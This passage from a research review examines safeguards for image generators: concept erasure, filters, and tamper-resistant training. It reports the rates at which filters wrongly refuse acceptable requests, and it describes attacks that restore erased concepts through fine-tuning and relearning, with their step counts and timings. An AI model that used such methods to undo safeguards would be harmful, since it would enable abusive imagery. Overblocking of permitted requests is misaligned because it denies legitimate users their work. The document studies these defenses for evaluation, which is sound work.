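| ESD-x | 7.9% | 14.6% | 18.64 | 25.11 | −0.17 |
| SPM | 5.5% | 5.8% | 19.40 | 26.29 | 0.09 |
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 24.4% | 17.77 | 24.70 | −0.30 |

SLD at its maximum setting removed the most unsafe content in both tests, but it considerably reduced image quality. Raising SLD from medium to maximum increased EP by 33 points and worsened all three image scores. AdvUnlearn was nearly as effective against adversarial prompts and had a much better FID, but its pictures matched their prompts less well. AdvUnlearn took about ten hours to train, while SLD needs no training but adds computation to every picture, so neither clearly requires less computation overall.

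ESD-u's score of 5.4 percent is surprising, since its developers had reported an 83 percent reduction in nudity. The likely reason is the long list of 14 keywords it had to erase. When Chen and colleagues used ESD-u to erase only "nudity", it removed 71 to 85 percent of nude pictures, depending on the source of the prompts. ESD learns to reverse the guidance for a piece of text. When that text contains all 14 keywords, the reversed direction mixes sex, weapons and distorted faces, and may not help much with any one of them. ESD-u also did badly on horror, the most common theme in the test, even when horror was its only target.

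The settings probably mattered too. The researchers used those recommended in each method's original paper, and they note that fine-tuning methods, especially ESD-u, depend on settings suited to each concept. An earlier version of the study, *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (2025), also suggests that uniform settings may explain the weak results. The 5.4 percent therefore reflects ESD-u's performance when applied to a broad policy without adjustment. A developer who erased one concept at a time, with some tuning, could expect much better results.

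The two EP columns also report results for different edited models. For the adversarial test, Chen and colleagues edited a separate model for each theme, so ESD-u's higher score there doesn't mean that it handles attacks better than ordinary prompts. With the same four nudity keywords, ESD-u removed 62 to 81 percent of nudity on ordinary prompts and 44 percent on adversarial ones.

Erasing more concepts also reduced image quality. After MACE erased all three themes, its pictures barely matched their captions, with a CLIP score of 16.39. When it erased only nudity, the score was 23.89 and FID improved from 51.24 to 21.20. UCE's FID also improved, from 33.67 for the full list to 19.24 for nudity alone. A policy that covers many kinds of harm can therefore reduce image quality far more than papers about erasing a single concept suggest.

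Some of the image scores for the full list may come from models with more extensive edits than the ones whose EP appears beside them. The earlier version has the same scores, even though it covered five themes, including hateful and political content. The benchmark also gives no image scores for the unedited model, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing methods with each other.

Chen and colleagues propose another measure of side effects, for nudity only. They subtract the EP for feet, armpits and bellies from the EP for breasts, genitals and buttocks. A high score means the safeguard concentrated on what most nudity policies forbid. Medium SLD scored 12 points and AdvUnlearn 10, while SalUn scored −6, meaning it removed exposed feet and bellies more thoroughly than genitals. The researchers suggest that SalUn had learned to associate the whole body with nudity. Someone who wants pictures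 of swimmers or yoga classes would notice the difference, although the COCO scores might not reflect it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SLD's first-place ranking applies only when the operator runs the code, since people who download the model can run it without steering. They also found that Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers filtered its training data, made only about 2 percent fewer unsafe pictures than version 1.4. The two versions use different text encoders, which again makes the effect of filtering hard to isolate.

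### Damage to related concepts

COCO captions describe things like kitchens, buses and dogs, and most have little to do with nudity or violence. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Text Prompts* that average scores on such captions can hide damage to things that resemble the erased concept. If a developer erases guns, for example, the model may get worse at drawing cameras. The researchers see a particular risk in methods that learn from reference pictures, because the model may pick up a shape or pose along with the concept and suppress that too.

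Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested related concepts systematically. They arranged 79 everyday objects into 11 broad categories, such as vehicles and furniture, and added sizes, colors and materials to make narrower concepts, such as "small red car". Each object appeared in 64 prompts, 5,056 in all, and every model made four pictures per prompt.

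Erasing a concept should also remove more specific versions of it, but leave all other concepts intact. If a developer erases "car", the model should no longer generate red cars but should still generate buses. The table shows how often CLIP recognized the requested concept in the generated images. Three vision-language models gave similar results.

| Model | Concepts to erase | Concepts to keep |
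|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

All six methods substantially harmed concepts they should have kept. Lu and colleagues saw a similar loss for unrelated objects, which was largest for the methods that best resisted attacks. In Saha and colleagues' tests, however, SPM did the most harm to other concepts and was also the least resistant to attacks, so a developer can also lose quality without gaining much protection.

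Erasing a concept did the most damage to concepts close to it. Erasing "red car", for instance, could turn a red bus white. Saha and colleagues found this pattern whether they measured closeness by the similarity of the CLIP text vectors or by how many parts of the description would have to change to get from one concept to the other. "Blue car" and "blue bus" are one change apart, while "blue car" and "large bus" are two apart.

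Erasing a broad category often failed to remove its members. After the researchers erased "vehicle", users could still get vehicles by asking for cars. In six of the categories, the model could still generate narrower concepts more than 80 percent of the time after the broader one was erased. Removing the members one after another worked better than removing them all together or erasing only the category's name. This is consistent with ESD-u's poor result with 14 keywords at once. But removing members one by one requires the developer to list them in advance.

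Sometimes the erased object disappeared but its attributes moved to another object. With "couch" erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produced two blue potted plants. This happened in 17 to 26 percent of cases, depending on the method, and more often than in the unedited model. A user would probably think the model had misunderstood the prompt.

*Erasing More Than Intended?*, a study presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, examined the same problem with more than 100 concepts. It tested concepts that look like the erased one, are often paired with it by name, or are related to it in meaning. It likewise found that erasure made models worse at things their developers had not meant to remove.

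These studies mostly involve ordinary objects, and Saha and colleagues left out people, so we can extend the results to harmful content only by analogy. The neighbors of nudity include swimwear, breastfeeding, classical sculpture and anatomical drawings, and the neighbors of gore include surgery and war photography. If erasure affects these neighbors as it affected buses, artists and medical illustrators would lose more than the average user. A direct test would erase nudity and ask doctors, art teachers and swimwear designers to judge the pictures they need.

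### Why rare harms lead to many false alarms

A filter's cost to legitimate users consists mainly of wrongful blocks. Their number depends heavily on how rare harmful pictures are. Suppose that a service makes 10 million pictures a day and that 0.1 percent of them are harmful. Its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful pictures and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works:

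| | Harmful pictures | Harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 99,900 |
| Passed | 500 | 9,890,100 |

The filter's precision, the share of flagged pictures that are harmful, is 9,500 / (9,500 + 99,900), or about 9 percent. It blocks more than ten harmless pictures for every harmful one, even though it correctly passes about 99 percent of harmless pictures. On a test set in which half the pictures were harmful, its precision would be 99 percent.

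A second check can reduce the false alarms. Suppose another classifier with the same error rates examines only the flagged pictures, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. It would clear all but 999 of the 99,900 innocent pictures and raise precision to 90 percent. But it would also release 475 of the harmful ones, raising the number missed from 500 to 975. In practice, the improvement in precision would be smaller because two classifiers tend to make mistakes on some of the same pictures.

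### Measured rates of wrongful refusal

Few operators publish how often they refuse acceptable requests. OpenAI does so in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI tested the prompt and output filters alone, and then together with the chat model, which can refuse a request before it reaches the generator. The table converts the published success rates into failure rates.

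| Test prompts | Unsafe result, filters only | Unsafe result, chat refusals added | Wrongful refusal, filters only | Wrongful refusal, chat refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Written by outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Erotic content, outside testers | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
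| Erotic content, automatic | 1.0% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |

The real-world scenarios are the closest to ordinary use. At their rates of 0.4 to 0.7 percent, a service that received 10 million acceptable requests a day would wrongly refuse 40,000 to 70,000. The rates are much higher for the other prompts, many of which testers wrote to probe the limits of the policy. This suggests that wrongful refusals fall mostly on people whose legitimate work is close to those limits.

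The table also shows that adding chat refusals lowered unsafe results on the outside testers' prompts by 1.6 percentage points but raised wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. If both figures are shares of the same set of prompts, OpenAI turned away about five acceptable requests for each unsafe result it prevented. The addendum doesn't make clear whether the wrongful refusals are a share of all prompts or only of the acceptable ones, so the true ratio may differ. An automated grader decided which requests were acceptable, at least in the tests of individual risk areas.

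These figures describe an older system. Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor the later card for Images 2.5 gives newer ones.

Prompt filters that react to offensive wording are especially error-prone. Chen and colleagues scored their prompts with Perspective API, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of text. All the 4chan prompts were highly toxic, but 77 percent of the resulting pictures were safe. Only 1.5 percent of the I2P prompts were highly toxic, yet 41 percent of their pictures were unsafe. A filter that blocked every highly toxic prompt would have stopped many harmless pictures and missed most of the harmful ones.

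The most detailed evidence of wrongful blocking in a particular group concerns young-looking adults. In March 2025 OpenAI did not let users edit uploaded photographs of real-looking children, and it enforced the rule with a classifier. The classifier found 97 percent of the children in a test set but recognized only 78 percent of the adults as adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, which is reasonable given the harm involved. But an adult who looks young may be unable to edit their own photograph, and trying another picture may not help.

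In the test, 80 percent of the people the classifier labeled as children were children. But more than half the people in the test set were children, and the proportion among real uploads is probably lower. If one uploaded portrait in ten showed a child and all the misjudged adults were labeled as children, only about a third of the people labeled as children would be children.

There is much less public evidence on how filters treat art, medical images, and people of different skin tones and body types. OpenAI's addendum has tables on skin tone, but they cover the people the generator draws, not whose pictures the filters block. The racial gaps in OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material concern missed abuse rather than false alarms. Chen and colleagues report that classifiers and people often disagreed about abstract or artistic pictures, but they give no separate error rate for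 these. To measure wrongful blocking, an operator could run its filters on images from medical textbooks, museum collections, and swimwear catalogs with models of different sizes and skin tones, and publish the share of each that the filters block.

### How the two kinds of mistake differ

A wrongful block affects one request, and the user usually knows it happened. They can reword the prompt, try again or appeal if the operator allows it, and the operator can use the complaint to correct the filter. If erasing a concept damages a model's other abilities, this affects everyone who uses the model, often without their knowledge. Someone who gets a poor anatomical drawing cannot tell whether the model was always bad at anatomy or became worse when a developer erased nudity.

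Filters also make it easier to change a policy that turns out to be too strict. OpenAI tried to stop its DALL·E models from drawing any public figure. With its 2025 generator, it allowed adult public figures, subject to its other rules and a right to opt out, because such pictures have educational, satirical and political uses. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behavior, describes a wider move from blanket refusals toward preventing specific harms. A company that had erased public figures from a model it hosted could also have reversed its decision by returning to the original weights, but it could not have restored them in copies that people had already downloaded.

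This comparison favors filters too much in some respects. A classifier that mistakes young-looking adults for minors will do so repeatedly with the same people, who may then lose their accounts if the operator suspends users after several blocks. Some filters rewrite the prompt instead of refusing it, so the user may not learn that anything was blocked, just as with an erased model. One advantage of erasure is that developers can look for its side effects before release, since the edited weights don't change afterward.

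For most users of a hosted service, filters still seem to cause fewer problems than erasure. OpenAI's filters wrongly refused fewer than 1 percent of requests in real-world scenarios, while Saha and colleagues found that erasing everyday objects made models much worse at drawing the concepts they were supposed to keep. Erasure is easier to justify when the target is narrow and has few legitimate uses, such as the face of someone who has asked a developer not to depict them. MACE's results on celebrities suggest that such an edit can leave most other faces intact. Nudity is a much harder target because so much art, medicine and ordinary life involves the human body.

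## What survives when the weights are released and fine-tuned

Supporters of erasure argue that it stays with a model after release, when no operator is there to filter the outputs. This argument fails if users can easily undo the erasure, because the model would then produce worse images without being any safer.

Once a model's weights are released, anyone running it can leave out the safeguards that sit outside the weights, including prompt filters, steering code and output filters. Casper and colleagues still consider filters worth supplying with open-weight models, but describe them as trivial to disable. Release is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its language model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than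 3 million times a month.

The only safeguards that remain in a downloaded model are the choice of training data and any edits to the weights, and users can change the weights by fine-tuning. Some do this to cause harm. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Most people who fine-tune a model have harmless aims, but they can undo a safeguard without knowing it.

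### Concept resurgence after harmless fine-tuning

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) coined the term "concept resurgence" for the return of an erased concept after harmless fine-tuning. They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1: ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, SDD, EraseDiff and SHS. SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. EraseDiff balances forgetting against preservation in two linked optimization problems. SHS, like SalUn, first finds the weights that matter most to the concept.

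The researchers erased four kinds of content in separate tests: 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three types of object (cars, ships and birds), and a group of unsafe themes (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). They then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen concepts from the same domain. After erasing celebrities, for example, they used pictures of other celebrities.

The table shows how often the erased content appeared in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after fine-tuning. Each kind of content had its own classifier, so the columns are not comparable with one another.

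| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | excluded |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
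| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Fine-tuning almost completely undid ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects. MACE lost much of its effect on celebrities but kept it on objects, and UCE barely changed in any test. On unsafe themes, though, UCE's model still produced unsafe images for 64.9 percent of the prompts before fine-tuning, so there was less removed content that could return. SalUn's small increase on the same test has a similar explanation. MACE was the only method that removed a large share of the unsafe content and kept most of it out after fine-tuning. SDD has no result for unsafe themes because the erasure left its model unable to generate usable images of anything.

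The Iron Man results are less certain. For example, MACE's increase from 10.0 to 26.7 percent is within the reported margins of error. The tests also did not cover nudity, the usual target of erasure.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found no resurgence when they fine-tuned the UCE model with LoRA, and only a little when they fine-tuned all its weights. They suspect that UCE's erasure lasted because its closed-form edit acts directly on the celebrity's name, while MACE handles the name through fine-tuning, which later fine-tuning may reverse more easily.

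UCE's stability is surprising because learned embeddings easily recovered erased objects from UCE models. The two results are compatible if UCE mainly cuts the link between a name and a picture. Training on other people's names and faces would not push the model to restore that link, but an attacker could still find an embedding that produces the picture without the name. A method that prevents accidental recovery during fine-tuning can still fail against a deliberate attack, so developers need to test for both.

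Erasing more celebrities or objects also made the erased concepts come back more strongly, but only with ESD. Sometimes a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to bring concepts back. Ten celebrities erased with MACE began to return within 20 training steps on 250 pictures.

Fine-tuned models sometimes drew an erased concept when the user had asked for something else. One drew a car, which was supposed to have been erased, when prompted for an airplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues call this incidental concept resurgence, and found it with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD in at least one of their object tests. If erased nudity returned this way, users of a drawing app could see it without asking for it, and the company behind the app might not know that its own fine-tuning was responsible.

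### A linear model of resurgence

To explain why erased concepts return, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyzed a much simpler model, in which the predicted noise is the noisy image xₜ multiplied by a matrix W. They assume that erasure worked perfectly, so W produces no output in the directions that represent the erased concept. These directions form a subspace, C. Fine-tuning changes W along directions that form another subspace, S. The part of the fine-tuning gradient that points back into C then has a size of at least

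2 · √(1 − αₜ) · √γ

Here αₜ is the share of signal in the noisy image, written ᾱₜ in earlier formulas. The overlap γ is 1 if S lies entirely inside C and 0 if at least one direction in S is at right angles to C. If αₜ is 0.75 and γ is 0.04, the gradient in C is at least 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the two subspaces overlap. Some overlap is likely, because two sets of directions in a very large space are rarely at exact right angles. They add that even a small gradient can change the weights a lot where the loss is nearly flat, because moving the weights there barely affects the loss.

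This analysis explains less than it appears to. In the linear model, if C has k dimensions, the gradient in C has a size of exactly 2 · √(1 − αₜ) · √k, whatever the fine-tuning pictures show. This is because every noisy training picture contains noise in every direction, including those where the erased network no longer predicts any. The weights would therefore move back into C even with no overlap, but this change would not necessarily bring back a recognizable face. The linear model also has no prompts, so it can't explain why UCE held and ESD did not. The researchers say it is an open question whether their analysis extends to nonlinear networks.

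The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory. They show that a developer cannot assume an erasure will survive a customer's ordinary fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues also ask whether the developer who promised a safe model or the customer who changed it is responsible when the erasure fails.

### Deliberate relearning with example pictures

An attacker can try to restore an erased concept by fine-tuning the model on pictures that show it. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, measured how well this works on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten everyday objects and five artists' styles with ESD and UCE, then tried to restore each one in two ways, neither of which was meant to be the strongest possible attack.

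One attack was ordinary personalization, which needs the erased model's weights and a few pictures of the object. The other reversed ESD's training so that it strengthened the concept instead of suppressing it. The formula for this attack appears to take its target from the original model, so the attacker would need both the original and erased models. The table gives the average share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the object.

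| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After personalization | After reversed ESD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Personalization restored more than half of the original recognition rate for both methods, including UCE, which had held up well against harmless fine-tuning. For one of the objects, personalization took about four minutes on a consumer graphics card, and the reversed training took about six.

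Liu and Zhang conclude that the two methods suppress concepts without removing them. They may be right, but personalization is poor evidence for this because it can also teach a model something new, as it did with Creţu and colleagues' cartoon character. Some of Liu and Zhang's results suggest that their models also learned from the example pictures. After personalization, the UCE model drew a recognizable chain saw in 98.5 percent of pictures, compared with 77.3 percent for the original model. Recognition of golf balls fell from 68.5 to 15.0 percent, so the training did not simply reverse the edit.

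Only a comparison with a model never trained on images of the object could show whether fine-tuning recovers what the erasure left behind or teaches the object from scratch. A developer deciding whether to release a model may not need to know which. If anyone with a few pictures and a gaming computer can add the concept in minutes, the erasure is a weak barrier either way.

### Relearning from the unerased original

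Concept Score Relearning, published by Tae and colleagues in September 2026, avoids the need to collect example pictures. It uses the original, unerased model to generate pictures of the concept and to determine how the concept's name should change the model's predictions, then trains the erased model toward those predictions. It works on both Stable Diffusion and FLUX.

The researchers tested it on six erasure methods, including ESD, MACE and EraseAnything. The table shows the average share of prompts that produced forbidden content. The nudity figures use their strict count.

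| Model | Nudity, erased | Nudity, relearned | Violence, erased | Violence, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 7.6% | 50.5% | 21.3% | 71.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 8.6% | 40.3% | 39.0% | 59.9% |

Relearning raised both rates for every erasure method on both models. It took about two and a half minutes for Stable Diffusion and five minutes for FLUX on one data-center GPU. FLUX's newer architecture gave no extra protection, at least with these erasure methods. Even with EraseAnything, which was designed for FLUX, the nudity rate rose from 10.2 to 52.6 percent.

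Results for individual methods varied a good deal. After relearning, MACE had the lowest nudity rate of the six methods on Stable Diffusion, at 20.0 percent, and the highest on FLUX, at 58.3 percent. Developers therefore cannot assume that an erasure method that lasts on an old model will last equally well on a new one.

Passing one relearning test also proves little. ReFLUX, an earlier relearning attack designed for FLUX, did not raise the nudity rate on FLUX for three of the six methods. Developers who tested only with ReFLUX could have concluded that ESD and MACE resist fine-tuning.

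Concept Score Relearning has almost no practical value to an attacker. Tae and colleagues state that it requires the public, unerased original model, and anyone who has that model can already use it to generate the forbidden images. The attack is useful mainly as a test of how far an erased model is from recovering the concept. Even then, the original model acts as a teacher and supplies a great deal of information about the concept, so the results don't show how much the erased model had kept.

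### What erasure can mean when the original is public

Nearly all research on erasure uses models whose original weights were already public, so someone who wants forbidden images can download the original model, however thorough the erasure is.

An erased version of a model can still protect people who prefer it, such as a school that wants a model for its art classes or a small company without its own filters. For these users, concept resurgence is a greater concern than deliberate relearning, because they may fine-tune the model but don't want to undo the erasure.

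The argument for erasure is stronger when a developer edits a model before its first release and keeps the original private. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, a paper on a related safeguard, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) explicitly assume that an attacker can't get the unprotected version of any component the developer has changed, since swapping it in would restore the original model without any training. However, their experiments use Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose original is public, as a stand-in for a model released only in protected form.

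Keeping the original model private would block some of the attacks described above. Users could not download it, and Concept Score Relearning would have no teacher model. But harmless fine-tuning could still bring a concept back, as Suriyakumar and colleagues found without using the original. Personalization would also still work, since it needs only the erased weights and some pictures. The available evidence suggests that an erasure could be undone even if the original stayed private, though with somewhat more effort.

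The effort needed to restore an erased concept through fine-tuning depends on how hard it is to find the necessary pictures, and pictures of nudity, gore or a particular person are usually easy to find. An attacker could also use another open-weight model from which the concept was never removed. Removing a concept from one model therefore makes the biggest difference when that model is clearly better than the unprotected alternatives.

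The developer also has to edit a component that users can't replace. Users could easily reverse an edit to a public text encoder, such as CLIP or T5-XXL, even if the rest of the original model stayed private.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Since ordinary erasure gives way so quickly, some researchers have tried to build in tamper resistance. Most of their methods rehearse the attack. During training, the developer's code fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful pictures, checks what the copy can now do, and adjusts the real model so that the same attack would work less well. In general form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimize

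R(φ(θ)) + λ · K(θ)

Here φ(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, R is high if the attacked model can produce the concept, K measures damage to harmless pictures, and λ sets the balance between the two. Calculating exactly how a change in θ affects the result of a long attack takes a lot of memory, so developers often approximate it by calculating the gradient of R at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones.

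IMMA was an early method of this kind for image generators. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) describe IMMA and compare it with their own method. IMMA simulates an attacker trying to lower the model's error on harmful pictures, and changes the starting weights to keep that error high. When the researchers tried to teach a protected model Van Gogh's style, the model produced only noise. But it also became much worse at drawing and learning harmless things, and IMMA needs a separate round of training for each attack technique. These findings come from the developers of a competing method, though they acknowledge that IMMA resisted attacks more strongly than theirs did.

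GIFT does not simulate an attack. Its training alternates between harmless pictures, on which the model practices normally, and harmful ones, on which it minimizes

−‖ε(xₜ, c) − ε‖² + β · Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − nⱼ‖²

The first term rewards the model for predicting the noise ε badly. The second pushes the activity zⱼ in each layer j toward random noise nⱼ with the same mean and variance. Abdalla and colleagues added this term because a model with poor output may still hold useful information in its inner layers, which fine-tuning could exploit.

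GIFT was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten artists' styles and pornographic images. A model from which ESD had erased Van Gogh's style regained it by step 100 of the fine-tuning attack. The GIFT model resisted until about step 600, then began to reproduce pictures much like those in the attacker's training set. It still couldn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. This limit matters because an attacker gains little from copies of pictures they already have. In an attack with pornographic pictures, the GIFT model produced noisy or failed images throughout, but it still learned harmless concepts.

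Abdalla and colleagues protected each model against only one concept at a time, and they acknowledge that future attacks may get around GIFT. The method also needs a representative set of harmful pictures, which is a serious obstacle when the pictures are illegal. One encouraging but unexplained result is that a protected model resisted pornographic fine-tuning better after the researchers fine-tuned it on a harmless scene with a barn and mountains.

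### Patronus and the filter inside the decoder

*PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) combines tamper resistance with an output filter built into the decoder. It retrains the decoder to return a nearly blank picture whenever the latent represents something pornographic. Users can't switch this filter off by deleting a line of code, because the model needs a decoder to produce any picture. *PATRONUS* also trains the U-Net to suppress unsafe images, then uses simulated attacks to make both the decoder and the U-Net harder to fine-tune.

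The simulations varied the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of pictures so that the model, Patronus, would learn to resist more than one form of attack. Li and colleagues then tested it with these and other settings, including several sizes of LoRA. In the main test, they fine-tuned the U-Net on 200 captioned pornographic pictures and measured how well the resulting images matched forbidden prompts. ESD failed after one or two training steps, and another erasure method, SafeGen, failed within about ten. Patronus still produced almost no recognizable content after 500 steps.

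Its protection began to fail when the attacker used more than about 500 steps and 2,000 pictures. Li and colleagues present this as 25 times the computing power and ten times the data needed to defeat earlier methods. The comparison is fair, but those methods were extremely easy to defeat. Liu and Zhang's relearning attacks on other erased models were about as long and took only minutes.

Patronus also depends heavily on keeping the original model private. The researchers tested the protected decoder with an unprotected U-Net, and the protected U-Net with an unprotected decoder, to see whether each part could still protect the model if the other failed. But both unprotected parts of their base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, are public, so a user could replace both protected parts without fine-tuning anything.

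### Why the length of the rehearsal matters

The defenses above are trained against simulated attacks that are much shorter than real ones. The training code for Patronus, for example, simulates 20 steps at a time. A short simulation can miss an attack that succeeds later. Suppose, as a simplified example, that one weight starts at 0, that an attack moves it one-tenth of the remaining distance toward 1 at each step, and that the concept reappears when the weight passes 0.5. After three steps the weight is only 0.27, so a developer who stopped the simulation there would see nothing to correct. After ten steps it is 0.65 and the concept is back.

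Kang and colleagues tested this problem directly, although they were protecting pictures rather than erasing a concept. Before publishing their work, artists can add faint changes that disrupt attempts to edit it with an image generator. Kang and colleagues strengthened this effect by training Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to turn these protected pictures into high-contrast patterns. They then simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model to treat protected pictures normally.

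The experiment compared three versions of the training. The first had no simulated attacks, and the second used simulated attacks of three to five steps. The third also ran a longer simulated attack once per training epoch, recorded how far it had moved the weights, and started the short simulations from that point. The protection score measures how different edits of the same picture look with and without protection. An untrained model scores 0.225. Fidelity measures how closely the model reproduces ordinary pictures, compared with the original autoencoder.

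| Training | Protection before attack | Protection after attack | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated attacks | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| Short simulations | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| Long simulations | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

Short simulations did not help. The first two versions both lost their protection within one epoch of the attack, while the version trained with long simulations kept most of its protection for all 20 epochs. The researchers found that the short simulations pointed in roughly the right direction at first but matched the real attack less and less as it went on.

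Long simulations also made the model worse at reproducing ordinary pictures, which affects everyone who uses it. The loss of 5.2 decibels means the average squared error was about 3.3 times as large. The protection was also uneven. A second training run kept a score of only 0.495, and the attack changed just one part of the autoencoder. Kang and colleagues describe their result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

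The experiment suggests that a defense tested only against attacks like those in its own simulations may fail soon afterward. It does not show that long simulations would work equally well for nudity or a person's face.

### Developers' claims and outside tests

Tamper resistance tends to look stronger in developers' own tests than in outside tests. Casper and colleagues report in their 2026 review that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defense, the best ones last only several hundred steps, and ordinary safeguards fail within dozens of steps.

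Part of this gap comes from the difference between counting steps and counting examples. One training step usually uses several examples, so with 16 per step, 10,000 examples amount to 625 steps. The rest probably reflects the wider range of attacks that outsiders try. Casper and colleagues note that a defense can hold under one set of training choices and fail under another, and that fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with a model. Users can also remove some of the model's weights, store the weights at lower precision, or merge the model with another.

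The review relies mostly on studies of language models, so its numbers may not carry over to image generators. But in their developers' own tests, GIFT weakened after about 600 fine-tuning steps and Patronus after about 500. Those figures are close to what independent tests found for the best language-model defenses, and independent attacks could well weaken GIFT and Patronus in fewer steps.

"Robust" can also mean different things in different tests. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, present an erasure method called TRuST, which keeps updating its choice of which neurons to edit during training. They report up to 14 times fewer successful attacks than with earlier methods, but they define robustness by whether ordinary and adversarial prompts can produce unsafe images, which is different from whether the erasure survives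 fine-tuning. TRuST can also erase a harmful combination, such as a child drinking beer, while keeping both of its parts. This is appealing for child safety because the model would still be able to generate harmless pictures of children. But the combination could be easy to relearn because the model retains both parts.

Casper and colleagues doubt that any defense against harmful fine-tuning can be permanent, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo a safeguard in any model. The practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning expensive, but even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering training data has produced more durable results in language models, but image generators trained on filtered data have so far been much easier to fine-tune.

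Once someone has fine-tuned a protected model, they can also publish the result, and everyone else can use it without repeating the training. Casper and colleagues describe growing precedent for people modifying and sharing models specifically for harmful purposes. A defense that stops 99 percent of would-be attackers may therefore achieve little if the remaining one percent share their models.

Tamper resistance may be more useful when fine-tuning would break a safeguard by accident. A company that adapts a model to its product catalog isn't looking for the settings most likely to break a safeguard, and it has no reason to train on pornography. A defense that survives several hundred steps of deliberate attack might also survive this kind of fine-tuning. GIFT's results with harmless pictures suggest this, but a proper test would repeat Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments on models protected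 with GIFT or Patronus.

### Testing for content that nobody can lawfully generate

Developers rarely publish tests of how their models behave after tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately fine-tuning it for harmful behavior before release. Testing image generators raises an additional legal problem, because a developer checking whether someone could fine-tune a model to make child sexual abuse material would have to train it on such material and then generate more.

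Testers can get around this problem by using lawful stand-ins, such as Creţu and colleagues' children wearing glasses, or by examining the model's predictions without producing a picture. For the second method, a tester adds noise to an existing image, has the model predict the noise, and records the error. A low error suggests that the model can generate images of that kind. An organization that lawfully holds abuse material for investigations could run this test and give the developer only the error values.

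Such a score would need careful interpretation. In some of Li and colleagues' attacks on Patronus, the U-Net's error on pornographic images fell almost to the level of the unprotected model, yet they report that it still could not generate unsafe content. A low error might also come from a general ability to draw people. The score would describe only the model as released. Measuring what it could do after harmful fine-tuning would require someone to create a model that can produce abuse imagery, even if they never used it to generate an image.

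## What several layers of defense buy, on a hosted service and after release

A fourth position in the dispute over erasure, output filters and training data filtering is that developers should combine several approaches. OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, for example, both filter their training data and then add other safeguards.

The best argument for combining defenses is that they rely on different information. Suppose someone uploads a clothed photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version. To succeed, the request has to get past every layer. Filtered training data or erasure may have left the model bad at drawing naked bodies. An input filter can check the photograph and the instruction together, and an output filter can detect nudity in the result even if the request was worded innocently. If the person keeps trying, the operator can notice the repeated blocks and close the account.

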